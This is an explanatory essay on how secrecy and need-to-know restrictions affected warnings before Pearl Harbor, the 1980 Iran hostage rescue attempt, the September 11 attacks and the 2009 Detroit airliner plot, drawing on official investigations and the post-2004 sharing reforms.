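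She did think the division of information mattered. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* quotes her finding that no person or agency ever had "at any given moment all the signals existing." Secrecy caused trouble even among the few people who could read Magic. They had no time to review it critically, and each assumed the others would interpret it the same way, so they had little reason to ask each other.

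But her main argument was that the Americans had the relevant signals and failed to anticipate the attack because they also had too much irrelevant material. Officials in Washington were following the war in Europe as well as Japan, and had already gone through alerts in June, July and October 1941. Japan hid its preparations and planted false clues. The last estimates before the attack correctly listed British and Dutch territories that Japan might strike but did not include Pearl Harbor. People also paid more attention to signals that fitted what they expected.

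A Japanese message about the ships at Pearl Harbor shows how a signal could be lost in this way. The Central Intelligence Group's *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a memo by the CIA's predecessor on the joint committee's findings, describes the message, dated 15 November. In it, Tokyo asked for a report on the ships in harbor at least twice a week, at irregular times, and for extra care to keep the reports secret. American codebreakers translated it on 3 December. Japan was also investigating naval installations at Seattle, San Diego, Panama and Manila, and no senior officer in Washington treated the Pearl Harbor message as special, though after the attack it looked like a request for targets.

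Wider distribution alone does not solve this problem. Suppose ten messages in a thousand concern a coming attack. A commander who receives all thousand must find the ten himself, while one who receives only the ten depends on someone in Washington having recognized them. The committee thought Washington was right not to send the commanders all of Magic but should have sent them the relevant parts as estimates. Writing a useful estimate takes someone who sees the secret material and understands what a fleet in harbor needs to know.

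Lyman Kirkpatrick, who reviewed the book for the CIA, thought that by the 1960s its pessimism about future surprises was less justified. He believed the postwar intelligence agencies had largely eliminated the weaknesses she described, but investigators of the September 11 attacks later found some of them again.

### Whether Magic would have saved the fleet

Nobody can show that Magic contained a direct warning. Marshall wrote that it made no reference to Japanese intentions toward Hawaii until one last message, which reached American officials the day after the attack. According to HistoryNet, Japan never sent the plan by radio, so codebreakers could not have found it. Several other revealing messages were still untranslated on 7 December. Washington had only a handful of Japanese translators, and some intercepts reached them by ordinary mail, so letting more people read Magic would not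 have produced the translations any sooner.

Other people who had the material also failed to foresee the attack. The British had a Purple machine, skilled translators, and a strong interest in protecting the American fleet, but they gave no warning. The Navy in the Philippines had a machine too, but General Douglas MacArthur lost much of his air force on the ground hours after learning about Pearl Harbor.

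Even so, none of these readers was responsible for the ships at Pearl Harbor. A question about the harbor's berths was one item among hundreds in Washington, but to Kimmel it would have been a question about his own fleet. This is the best argument that Magic would have helped him. Charles Willoughby, MacArthur's intelligence chief, went much further in 1945. He swore that a competent officer who saw the messages from 14 November onward would "instantly" have identified Pearl Harbor as the target. But Willoughby already knew about the attack, and the officers who read the messages at the time did not reach his conclusion.

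Kimmel and Short also made little use of the warnings they did receive. Kimmel had written in February that a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor was possible, and in March two officers in Hawaii jointly predicted one from the air. In early December Washington told Hawaii that Japanese consulates were destroying their codes. Expert witnesses later agreed that this had meant war. Kimmel's intelligence officer told him that he had no reliable information on four Japanese aircraft carriers. On the evening of 6 December, Short heard about a suspicious telephone call from Honolulu to Japan that mentioned aircraft flights, searchlights and ships. Short saw no reason for excitement, and nobody told Kimmel about the call.

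The two commanders could have discovered their worst mistake without Magic, by checking with each other. Short assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, while Kimmel assumed that the Army had put its radar, guns and fighters on alert.

The joint committee concluded that the commanders had enough information to judge the situation correctly and that more information would not have changed this. An earlier Navy court had examined Stark's failure to pass information to Kimmel. T. L. Gatch, the Navy's chief legal officer, called any causal link between that failure and the disaster "entirely speculative" in a review printed in the U.S. Congress's *Congressional Investigation Pearl Harbor Attack*. The link was unproven but may still have existed. The messages about the harbor might have led Kimmel to send out more patrols or keep more guns manned, which could have reduced the losses,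 but they are much less likely to have prevented the attack. The joint committee still warned against restricting secrets so tightly that it harms an organization's work.

### The forecasters and the pilots

In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. On the night of 24 April 1980, eight American helicopters left the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* to rescue them. The helicopters had to fly nearly 600 nautical miles to Desert One, a refueling site where they would meet C-130 transport planes carrying the rescue troops. The commander needed at least six working helicopters to continue from there, but only five were usable, so he called off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit one of the C-130s, and eight men died.

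The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, asked six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway to find out what had gone wrong. The public version of their findings is the Joint Chiefs' *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), usually called the Holloway report. The group had access to all the documents and interviewed everyone it considered important. It had no power to punish anyone and wrote mainly to improve future missions.

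The planners had a compelling reason for secrecy, since the captors could move or kill the hostages if they learned that a rescue was coming. Each part of the force therefore received only the portions of the plan that seemed essential to its job. Some intelligence officers had to work without knowing the purpose. Those who dealt with the requests regularly worked it out, though, and some felt they could have helped more if they had known from the start. As far as the group could find, nobody issued a complete written plan.

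The rule also separated pilots from weather forecasters, although the two groups normally talk directly. The forecasters belonged to the task force's intelligence section, and an intelligence officer carried their information to the pilots on visits to the training sites. Without direct contact, pilots could not ask which hazards the forecasters were least sure about, and the forecasters could not learn what the pilots had failed to understand.

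One of those hazards was suspended dust, fine dust that hangs in the air and can cut visibility severely over long distances. The task force had information about it by December 1979, from an intelligence survey published in 1970. The weather section of the plan included a table of how often it occurred, by place and month. Yet the helicopter pilots said nobody had told them about it, and the C-130 pilots didn't know either.

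About three hours into the flight, the helicopters ran into two areas of dust. They were flying by sight with night-vision goggles, and the formation broke up. The leader landed for a time, and the helicopters that reached Desert One were 50 to 85 minutes late.

### How much the missing warning mattered

The Holloway group listed the handling of the dust as one of 11 major issues, out of 23 it examined. But it thought that direct contact between pilots and forecasters was unlikely to have changed the outcome that night, and it was not sure that the dust would even have come up. The forecast for 24 April did not predict poor visibility over long stretches of the route, so a forecaster could have told the pilots about the general danger but not about those particular clouds. Pilots who understood the danger might have turned back early and preserved the chance to try again on another night.

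The group named unexpectedly frequent helicopter failures and poor visibility as direct causes of the cancellation. It said that no single action had caused the failure and that none of its alternatives could have guaranteed success.

Information that the crews lacked during the flight probably mattered more than the missing briefing. The pilot of Helicopter 5 lost several important instruments in the dust and turned back to the *Nimitz* when he was about 25 minutes from clear air and 55 minutes from Desert One. The crew of the leading C-130 knew that the weather there was good, but the force was keeping strict radio silence, and nobody told him. He later said that he would probably have continued if he had known. Desert One would then have had six usable helicopters, the minimum the mission needed. The group thought a secure message could have told him with little risk.

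The crew of Helicopter 6 had landed in the desert and abandoned the aircraft after a warning of a possible crack in a rotor blade. They followed normal procedure, but they did not know how rarely the warning meant real danger. In more than 38,000 flying hours, no helicopter of that model had ever had a cracked blade spar, the main structural beam inside the blade. The manufacturer had also calculated that a cracked spar would last about 15 hours at 130 knots. The same warning had come up in training, but nobody had researched it for the crews, so they lacked this information even though nobody had kept it secret from them.

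Two of the three lost helicopters might therefore have kept going if their crews had known more. The third had a broken hydraulic pump, which more information would not have fixed.

The group also thought the mission should have had more helicopters, and wrote that, secrecy aside, the planners could have launched 11. The Christian Science Monitor quoted Holloway as saying he would "feel pretty dumb" if he now called eight adequate. A rough calculation can compare adding helicopters with informing the crews better. If each helicopter had a five-in-eight chance of being usable at Desert One, the rate that night, a force of eight would have had at least six about 37 percent of the time, and a force of 11 about 81 percent. If better information had saved one of the three that failed, each helicopter's chance would have been six in eight, and a force of eight would have had at least six about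 68 percent of the time. One night is a poor basis for a failure rate, and the dust affected all the helicopters at once, so the figures only suggest that better information could have helped nearly as much as three more aircraft.

Even with six helicopters at Desert One, the force would have had to reach Tehran and storm the embassy to free the hostages. It was already late, and the delay could have endangered the next stage. The group considered the odds of success in Tehran largely conjecture.

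The helicopter crews also received information they would have been better off without. An unevaluated report on Iranian radar went straight to them, and it contradicted the intelligence analysts' final conclusions. The group found that uncertainty about radar played an important part in the decision to turn Helicopter 5 back. As with the weather, the pilots needed to talk directly with specialists who could tell them how much to trust a report.

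The report to the Joint Chiefs of Staff uses "operations security" for several measures. Separating forecasters from pilots kept information from members of the force. Radio silence and the small number of helicopters were mainly meant to keep Iran from noticing the flight, although the silence also kept the crews uninformed. The case for more helicopters therefore doesn't count against need-to-know. The group was reluctant to call the security too strict, because the mission stayed secret until the aircraft had left Iran. But it thought that most of its suggested changes would have been safe with a more precise security plan, one based on "selective disclosure rather than minimum disclosure."

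The group recommended a standing panel of perhaps five to seven experienced officers, some of whom would review each secret plan without helping to write it. The rescue planners had considered a similar arrangement but rejected it to limit the number of people who knew about the plan, so they reviewed their own work. Three or four reviewers would have been a small addition to a force of well over a hundred, though each would have known the whole plan.

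## Warnings that were not put together before 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's terrorist network, hijacked four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Before Pearl Harbor, nobody had seen everything the government knew about a coming attack, and Congress created the CIA in 1947 partly so that one agency could. Even so, by the summer of 2001 officials in several agencies held facts about the plotters that nobody had put together.

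Two investigations provide most of the evidence. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, covers the last months before the attacks. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, covers the FBI in more detail, using computer records of who opened which document and when. The records help because most of the people involved said they remembered little or nothing, though several said they only skimmed much of what they opened. The inspector general also had no authority over the CIA and depended on its cooperation.

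### The two men from the Malaysia meeting

In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, learned that several members of an "operational cadre" planned to travel to Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, in early January. It reported three first names, Khalid, Nawaf and Salem, to the CIA and the FBI. The 9/11 Commission found in *Foresight — and Hindsight*, a later chapter of its report, that the NSA could have used its own database to work out that Nawaf was probably Nawaf al-Hazmi, an old friend of Khalid's. But the NSA saw its job as answering other agencies' requests, and no agency asked it to identify the men.

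The CIA identified Khalid as Khalid al-Mihdhar and obtained a copy of his passport, which contained a multiple-entry US visa. His visa application gave New York as his destination. An FBI agent posted to the CIA's bin Laden unit, whom the inspector general calls Dwight, opened the cables about the visa within hours. (Both investigations gave most of the officials false first names.) At about 9:30 that morning, Dwight began drafting a report to tell the FBI about the visa.

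At about 4 p.m., a CIA desk officer added a note to the draft asking Dwight to hold it for now, on the instructions of the unit's deputy chief. About three hours later, the same desk officer cabled CIA stations abroad that the travel documents had gone to the FBI. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had sent them. In mid-January, Dwight asked the deputy chief whether the report was "a no go" or needed rewriting, and investigators found no reply.

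Nobody knows why the CIA held back the report. The unit sent out more than 1,000 such reports between July 1999 and the attacks, most of them to the FBI, so the reason cannot be a general refusal to tell the FBI anything.

Four FBI employees worked in the CIA unit that January, and each opened at least one document that mentioned the visa. They needed permission to pass CIA information to the FBI, even by telephone. A CIA officer working at FBI headquarters briefed two FBI supervisors about the Malaysia meeting. He then wrote down exactly what he had told them, in case the FBI later complained that he had left something out. He did not mention the visa in this account, although he had opened several documents about it.

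Mihdhar and Hazmi flew to Bangkok on 8 January, and the CIA lost track of them. A week later they flew to Los Angeles. In early March, CIA officers in Bangkok reported that Hazmi had taken that flight. By then the desk officer who had followed the case had moved on to other work. Nobody told the FBI or asked the State Department to put Hazmi on its watchlist of suspected terrorists.

Hazmi and Mihdhar settled in San Diego under their real names. Hazmi was listed in the telephone directory, and in late May they rented a room from an FBI informant. Mihdhar left the country in June 2000.

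That October, al Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen, killing 17 sailors. FBI agents in New York, who were investigating the bombing as a crime, were looking for a man known as Khallad, who had helped direct it. In January 2001 an informant shared by the CIA and the FBI said he was 90 percent certain that a surveillance photograph from Kuala Lumpur showed Khallad, which connected the Malaysia travelers to the *Cole*.

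The FBI agent who attended these interviews did not understand the informant's languages, so he relied on the reports the CIA circulated afterwards. The CIA officer recorded the identification only in an internal cable. FBI staff wrongly believed that the circulated reports were complete, so they had no reason to ask for more. The informant had mistaken Hazmi for Khallad, but Khallad had been at the meeting and appeared in another photograph that nobody showed the informant.

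In May 2001 the CIA official whom both investigations call John reviewed the old cables. He was on loan to the FBI and had been the bin Laden unit's deputy chief when it held back Dwight's report. He concluded that "something bad was definitely up." But he was worried about an attack in Southeast Asia, and the Commission found that he did not suggest to his FBI counterpart that any of the men might be in the United States.

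On 11 June, an FBI headquarters analyst called Jane took three of the photographs to a meeting with the *Cole* investigators in New York. The agents asked why the men had been photographed and followed, and where the other photographs were. Jane had found NSA reports that connected Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East, a facility the agents knew from an earlier case. But a notice on the reports barred sharing them with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission, so she did not tell the agents about them.

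A CIA analyst called Dave was also in the room. He knew about Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight and the identification of Khallad, but he volunteered nothing. He later said he was not authorized to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Jane had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers. Two days later Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

John had also asked Mary, an FBI analyst posted to the CIA, to review the Malaysia material in her free time. She started on 24 July. On 21 August she found the cable about Hazmi's flight, more than 17 months after it arrived, and immediately understood its importance. The next day, immigration officials told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. Both men were on the watchlist by 24 August.

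Jane asked the FBI's New York office to find Mihdhar, but she marked the request "Routine," which gave the office 30 days. A *Cole* investigator wanted to join the search, but she told him he could not because he worked on criminal cases and this was an intelligence matter. He replied in an angry email that "someday someone will die." The office gave the search to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The agent checked New York databases and the hotel Mihdhar had listed on his entry form, and on 11 September he asked the Los Angeles office for help. According to the staff of the congressional Joint Inquiry, Mihdhar and Hazmi were aboard the plane that hit the Pentagon that morning.

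### The wall between intelligence and criminal investigators

Jane was trying to obey what officials called "the wall." It grew out of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which set up a special court to approve wiretaps, and later searches, aimed at foreign powers and their agents. Unlike for an ordinary warrant, the government did not have to show probable cause of a crime. But an official had to certify that "the purpose" was to obtain foreign intelligence.

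Judges wanted to keep prosecutors from using intelligence warrants to get around the stricter rules for criminal cases. Following a 1980 appeals court decision, they required foreign intelligence to be the primary purpose of the surveillance. If prosecutors took control of an intelligence investigation, a court might throw out the evidence. But the law did not forbid sharing. The inspector general explains that Congress had expected evidence of crimes found through this surveillance to reach criminal investigators.

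In July 1995, Attorney General Janet Reno issued written procedures requiring the FBI to notify the Justice Department's Criminal Division when the facts reasonably indicated that someone had committed, or might commit, a significant federal crime. Prosecutors could give advice that would keep a prosecution possible, but they could not direct the surveillance. The department's Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, which took applications to the surveillance court, had to be told about these contacts and, during surveillance, given a chance to take part. The Los Angeles Times' *Fingers Point at an Intelligence 'Wall'* reports that the Commission's staff thought the procedures were meant to force more sharing.

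In practice the FBI consulted prosecutors much less after 1995. The 1995 procedures did not give the policy office the power it had wanted to decide when the FBI could talk to prosecutors, but the office told the FBI to get its permission anyway. An FBI deputy director warned agents that breaking this rule was a "career stopper." Agents also feared that the office would refuse to seek a warrant if they had spoken to prosecutors. Most of the headquarters employees the inspector general interviewed were unfamiliar with the procedures. In July 2001 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *FBI Intelligence Investigations* that the FBI and the Criminal Division interpreted the procedures differently.

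The 1995 procedures dealt with contact between the FBI and prosecutors. By 1997 the FBI had also begun separating its own intelligence agents from its criminal agents, and a supervisor or lawyer decided what information could pass between them.

This separation became stricter in 2000, after the surveillance court learned of errors in about 100 applications. Many of the applications wrongly described how the FBI was keeping the two kinds of investigation apart. The court began requiring anyone who read material from this surveillance to sign a statement that criminal investigators could receive it only with the court's approval. The NSA could not quickly tell which of its reports drew on FBI surveillance, so it put a warning on all its counterterrorism reports to the FBI. To pass one to a criminal investigator, the FBI had to ask the NSA, which took an average of one to five business days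 to reply.

The court also refused to accept further applications based on the statements of one FBI supervisor. Headquarters staff told the inspector general that they had feared losing their jobs if they shared intelligence with criminal investigators. Sharing too much could ruin an analyst's career, but she was unlikely to get into trouble for holding intelligence back.

The NSA reports that Jane took to New York in June did carry a notice restricting their sharing, but she could have asked for permission. She had been planning the meeting since at least 24 May and had probably found the reports early enough to get an answer. In August she misunderstood the rules. The Commission concluded that the *Cole* agent could have looked for Mihdhar under the existing criminal case, and that the NSA had already approved giving him its information. Jane had consulted the FBI's lawyers, and she told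 the agent that they agreed with her.

The wall kept information from the *Cole* investigators because they were criminal investigators. Need-to-know, by contrast, would have favored telling them, since they needed the information to find the bombers.

### The Phoenix memo

On 10 July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, wrote a memo about people under investigation who were studying aviation in Arizona. He thought there were too many of them to be a coincidence and suggested that bin Laden might be sending students to American aviation schools. He asked headquarters to consider contacting the schools through field offices, discussing the theory with other intelligence agencies, and seeking access to the students' visa records.

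Williams mainly worried that students might learn where to hide a bomb on a plane or how to sabotage one. He was not predicting an attack by suicide pilots. He had no evidence of a specific plot, so he marked the memo "routine" and expected headquarters to take at least a couple of months to review it.

The memo named eight people who should see it, six at headquarters and two in New York. The inspector general found that only three of them read it before the attacks. The FBI's computer system notified people about a document only if someone had assigned them a task connected with it. The others named on the memo would have had to search the system for their own names, and employees rarely did that because it was cumbersome.

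An assistant at headquarters assigned the memo to an analyst in the Radical Fundamentalist Unit, who thought it belonged in the bin Laden unit. An analyst there agreed to research it when she had time, and the first analyst then marked the task closed on 7 August. The second analyst sent the memo to a colleague in another field office, who read it but did not reply. The second analyst then turned to more urgent threats and had not gone back to the memo by 11 September. No supervisor at headquarters read it, and nobody sent it to other agencies.

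The FBI had a separate division that was supposed to look for patterns across cases, but its only analyst working on bin Laden had transferred to another unit in early July, and the division had not replaced her. Sending a memo to every field office required several approvals, including the director's, and usually took several weeks.

The third reader, an agent on the New York bin Laden squad, thought Williams was wrong. Students from the Middle East commonly trained at American flight schools, and he thought the memo gave only weak evidence of a link to bin Laden. But he had received the memo for information only, so he did not tell Williams about his objections.

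His doubts were reasonable, because the memo contained no information about the September 11 plot or the people who carried it out. The Commission did not believe that acting on the memo promptly would have uncovered the plot, but it thought the memo might have made the FBI take its next suspicious flight student more seriously.

### The arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui

That student was Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen. According to the inspector general, a Minnesota flight school told the FBI on 15 August 2001 that he had paid in cash, had no background in aviation and wanted only to learn how to take off and land. He was training on a Boeing 747 simulator. FBI agents in Minneapolis learned that he held jihadist beliefs and had $32,000 in the bank that he could not plausibly explain. They suspected he might be planning to hijack a plane. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying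 his visa, and he was under a deportation order by 17 August.

FBI agents wanted to search Zacarias Moussaoui's laptop. An ordinary warrant required probable cause of a crime, which officials at FBI headquarters did not think they had. An intelligence warrant required probable cause that he was an agent of a foreign power, which could be a terrorist group. French officials connected him with Ibn al-Khattab, a rebel leader in Chechnya, but the FBI's lawyers decided this was not enough to seek the intelligence warrant. The bin Laden analyst who had taken on the Phoenix memo had similarly discounted a student's connection to Khattab because she thought Khattab did not take orders from bin Laden.

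Besides their links to Khattab, both cases went through the Radical Fundamentalist Unit. The inspector general found that the unit, which had first received the Phoenix memo, also handled the request to search Moussaoui's belongings. Its chief was named on the memo but had not seen it.

George Tenet, the CIA director, learned of the arrest on 23 August in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly." He considered it the FBI's case and did not raise it with the FBI or the White House. Thomas Pickard, the FBI's acting director, did not learn of it until 11 September.

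On 4 September FBI headquarters sent six agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a summary of the Moussaoui case. It left out the Minneapolis agent's belief that Moussaoui planned to hijack a plane. Headquarters had also told Minneapolis not to give the FAA the agent's fuller report, so his supervisor sent him to the local FAA office to explain in person. The FAA seems to have done nothing in response.

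Two days after the attacks, the British government obtained intelligence that Moussaoui had attended an al Qaeda training camp in Afghanistan. Ahmed Ressam, an al Qaeda trainee whom border officers had caught in December 1999 on his way to bomb Los Angeles airport, also recognized him from the camps. The Commission thought that either piece of information would have settled the argument about the warrant. The British did not yet have their intelligence in August, but Ressam was already cooperating with American investigators and might have identified Moussaoui if they had shown him a photograph.

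### Why each fact stopped where it did

The table sorts eleven missed handovers by their main cause, although several had more than one.

| Date | Fact | Who had it | Who lacked it | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | Nawaf's likely full name | NSA | CIA | Nobody assigned to ask |
| January 2000 | Mihdhar's US visa | CIA | FBI headquarters | CIA held the report, reason unknown |
| March 2000 | Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles | CIA | FBI and State Department | Nobody assigned |
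| January 2001 | Identification of Khallad | CIA | *Cole* investigators | Need-to-know restriction |
| May 2001 | The visa and the flight, found again | John | His FBI colleagues | Importance not seen |
| June 2001 | The visa, the flight and the identification | Dave | *Cole* investigators | Need-to-know restriction |
| June 2001 | Mihdhar's link to a suspected terrorist facility | Jane | *Cole* investigators | Legal rule, with no request for permission |
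| July–August 2001 | Phoenix memo | Three of the people named on it | The other five | Poor computers |
| July–August 2001 | Phoenix memo | Analysts handling cases | Analysts looking for patterns | Nobody assigned |
| August 2001 | NSA reports on Mihdhar | Intelligence staff | *Cole* investigators | Misunderstood legal rule |
| August 2001 | Moussaoui's arrest | FBI staff and the CIA director | FBI's acting director | Importance not seen |

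Need-to-know clearly stopped two of the eleven handovers and may have stopped the report on the visa. Legal rules, or misunderstandings of them, stopped two more. In the other six cases, the person with the information could probably have passed it on but had no duty to, did not see why it mattered, or used a computer system that did not alert the right people.

The count probably understates the harm that restrictions did. Various restrictions kept information four times from the *Cole* investigators, the people most likely to act on it. The inspector general believed that if the investigators had known about Khallad's identification, they would probably have looked into the others at the meeting, including Mihdhar and Hazmi.

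Secrecy made sharing harder even when the rules allowed it. The inspector general found that agents in the New York office could not handle the most sensitive intelligence at their desks, and that one squad of up to 25 people shared a single secure telephone.

Officials also restricted who saw general warnings. On 5 July 2001 White House and CIA officials briefed several domestic agencies about the al Qaeda threat. People who attended said they were told not to pass the information on, although a White House official remembered the instruction as less strict. An immigration official asked for a summary to send to field offices but never got one. On 6 August President Bush received an article headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US." The version sent to a wider group of officials the next day left out the reference to possible hijackings.

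Restricting access can also make other failures worse. If each person who receives a fact has a 10 percent chance of seeing why it matters, the chance that at least one of them does rises from 10 percent with one reader to 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰) with twenty independent readers. But readers are not independent when each assumes that somebody else will act. Several people in the bin Laden unit opened the cable about Hazmi's flight, and none of them acted on it. CIA employees also thought that at least one of the FBI staff posted there was supposed to make sure that information reached the FBI. The FBI staff, whose duties nobody had written down, did not think this was their job.

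Even a single unit could fail to connect its own reports. By late August the CIA's bin Laden unit had received reports about an al Qaeda planner known as Mukhtar, and a report that Mukhtar was a nickname of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who turned out to be the chief planner of the attacks. According to a June report, Mohammed was recruiting people to travel to the United States. The Commission found that nobody made the connection, and no rule about sharing with other agencies would have helped.

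### Whether sharing would have stopped the attacks

The strongest case that the attacks could have been prevented concerns Mihdhar and Hazmi, because the government knew their names and the men used them openly. The Commission believed the FBI might have found them with more people and a different approach, though it would also have needed luck. Some FBI witnesses said agents could only have followed the men onto the planes. The Commission disagreed, because the FBI could have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case. Questioning them might have led to other plotters, and their detention alone might have derailed the plan.

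The Commission thought that timely watchlisting might have led officials to Mihdhar when he applied for his new visa or landed in New York, but it did not think that watchlisting alone was likely to have prevented the attacks. Al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country, and neither Mihdhar nor Hazmi was one of the pilots.

Each missed opportunity may have offered only a small chance of stopping the plot, but together they could have offered a much larger one. In an invented example with ten independent opportunities, each with a 5 percent chance of stopping the attacks, the chance that at least one would have worked is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The real opportunities were not independent, since agencies watching for threats abroad and agencies waiting for evidence of a plot at home would probably have missed several of them for the same reasons.

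In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart counts 23 occasions on which the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the plot. She attributes the failures mainly to organizational structures, habits and incentives left over from the Cold War. For example, the CIA had never made watchlisting suspected terrorists a routine part of its work, and the FBI rewarded agents for solving crimes rather than for analyzing threats. Reformers had seen many of these weaknesses. According to Zegart, commissions and other studies made 340 recommendations for improving intelligence between 1991 and 2001, and the government fully carried out only 35 of them.

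The history of the Phoenix memo fits Zegart's explanation well. The FBI had about ten analysts looking for patterns in terrorism by mid-2000, and colleagues often gave them routine searches to do. But her theory is hard to test because almost any failure in a large organization has some organizational cause. Investigators also identified her 23 occasions after they knew how the plot had worked.

Richard Posner, a federal judge, raised the problem of hindsight in a 2004 review of the Commission's report for The New York Times. He argued that it is almost impossible to act effectively against a kind of disaster that has never happened, because a government cannot prepare for every possibility. Wohlstetter had made a similar point about Pearl Harbor in her work on signals and noise. In August 2001 the FBI had about 70 full investigations open that it considered related to bin Laden. The agents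 did not know which names to look for, as someone reading the files today does.

Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, argued in *Good Literature and Bad History* (2006) that the Commission had played down the agencies' earlier analysis of al Qaeda to justify reorganizing them. He was defending the work of people he had helped lead, but some of the Commission's own evidence supports him. The president's daily briefings contained more than 40 articles related to bin Laden between 20 January and 10 September 2001, so the White House had general warnings. The Commission complained that nobody connected these warnings with the cases that agents and analysts were working on. It also argued in *Foresight — and Hindsight* that the warning methods developed since Pearl Harbor "were not really tried" against al Qaeda. For example, analysts had not listed the signs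 that terrorists might use planes as weapons, so nobody was looking for flight students.

Some people recognized the danger before the attacks, so hindsight is not the only reason the warnings look clear. Dwight started his report on the visa within hours, and Mary understood the cable about Hazmi's flight as soon as she read it. In August a Minneapolis supervisor told headquarters that he was trying to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center. His remark is weaker evidence than it seems. He admitted that he was trying to alarm headquarters, and people remember the remark because it came true. Investigators had less reason to record the many fears that came to nothing.

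Posner's objection is also much weaker against the simplest measures. A suspected al Qaeda operative with an American visa clearly belonged on a watchlist, even if nobody had imagined a suicide hijacking. The CIA later acknowledged that it should have put both men on one. A request to the State Department would have taken very little effort, so it would have been worth making even for a small chance of preventing an attack.

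## Wider sharing after 2004, the leaks that followed and the rules today

*How to Do It?*, the chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report that proposed reforms, said that in each missed opportunity the commissioners had studied, nobody was in charge of the case with the power to draw intelligence from any agency, assign tasks and make sure people carried them out. The commissioners regularly asked witnesses, "Who is the quarterback?" Much of the public debate after the attacks was about watchlists and "connecting the dots," which the commissioners considered symptoms of this deeper problem.

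The Commission also criticized need-to-know. An agency that demands proof of need before sharing information assumes that it can tell in advance who will use it and that the risk of a leak outweighs the benefit of wider sharing. The commissioners thought these Cold War assumptions were out of date. They also found that every agency had incentives not to share. The Commission wanted a culture of "need to share," in which agencies make information available to others who may need it without waiting to be asked.

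The commissioners called resistance to sharing the biggest obstacle to combining intelligence from all sources. The cases in their report only partly support this, because in many of them people were free to pass on a fact but did not. The Commission's chairman, Thomas Kean, later went further than the report. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), he said most commissioners felt the attack would have been prevented if the agencies had been talking to each other.

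### The 2004 reforms

The Commission wanted agencies to write each report first in its most shareable form, leaving out how they had obtained the facts. A reader who needed more could ask for it, and the network would record who had looked at what. Agencies would keep their own databases but let people in other agencies search them. Software would control access to each piece of data, so that logging on to the network would not give a person access to everything on it.

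Congress adopted most of this in the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. The act's sharing provisions, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, required the president to create an "information sharing environment" for terrorism information. The environment had to control access to data "rather than just systems and networks" and, as far as practicable, keep a continuous, unalterable record of use. Agency heads had to reduce overclassification and cut back unnecessary requirements to get the originating agency's approval before sharing material.

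The act also encouraged tearlines, which divide a report into a full version and a version for wider distribution that omits the source. The full version might say that the NSA had intercepted a call from a particular house, while the version below the line said only that a man named Nawaf planned to fly to Kuala Lumpur in early January. An immigration officer could use the second version without learning about the intercept. But if only three people knew Nawaf's plans, they could still infer from the shorter version that someone was listening.

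To put someone in charge, Congress created a Director of National Intelligence and gave legal standing to the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which President George W. Bush had set up by executive order that August. The center was to bring together all the government's intelligence on terrorism, except what was purely domestic. It could assign responsibilities to other agencies but could not direct their operations. The commissioners had also wanted it to plan joint operations and follow each case, though they had warned that such a center might concentrate too much power.

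In the *Information Sharing* chapter of its 2005 report, a separate presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction supported wider sharing but said that reformers too rarely mentioned the duty to protect sources, which often conflicts with sharing. It wanted agencies to use common principles to weigh the risk of exposing sources against the risk of withholding information.

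### The airliner plot of December 2009

On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. His device caught fire instead of exploding, and the crew restrained him. Al Qaeda's branch in Yemen had organized the plot.

On 18 November Abdulmutallab's father had told officials at the US embassy in Abuja, Nigeria, that he feared his son had come under the influence of extremists and planned to go to Yemen. Intelligence agencies also had reports about the Yemeni group's plans and about a partly identified man who was probably Abdulmutallab. A White House review (2010) found that analysts at the CIA and the NCTC had access to all of this, and concluded that poor information sharing did not appear to have contributed to the failure.

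The White House blamed poor analysis and unclear responsibility. Analysts were focused on threats to Americans in Yemen, and no part of the government took charge of following up the reports. The father's warning was not enough by itself to put Abdulmutallab on a watchlist. The other reports would have strengthened the case, but the watchlisting staff did not search all the databases that might have held them, and their software did little to link related records. A misspelled name also led the State Department to believe he had no valid US visa.

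The CIA and the NCTC had overlapping duties so that one could catch what the other missed, but the overlap helped little because both were focused on Yemen.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 points of failure. Four of them involve information that did not reach the right people:

- The CIA did not distribute reports to all the parts of the agency that needed them.
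- It did not send out a key report until after the attempted bombing.
- An FBI analyst could not open relevant reports because someone had set up her computer profile incorrectly.
- Analysts failed to make sure that all the relevant reports went out.

The published summary does not attribute any of these to a deliberate need-to-know decision, and it says nobody intended to limit access in the first case. Even so, the White House judged sharing too favorably. The Senate committee thought officers elsewhere who followed Yemen might have made the connection if the CIA had sent out the late report.

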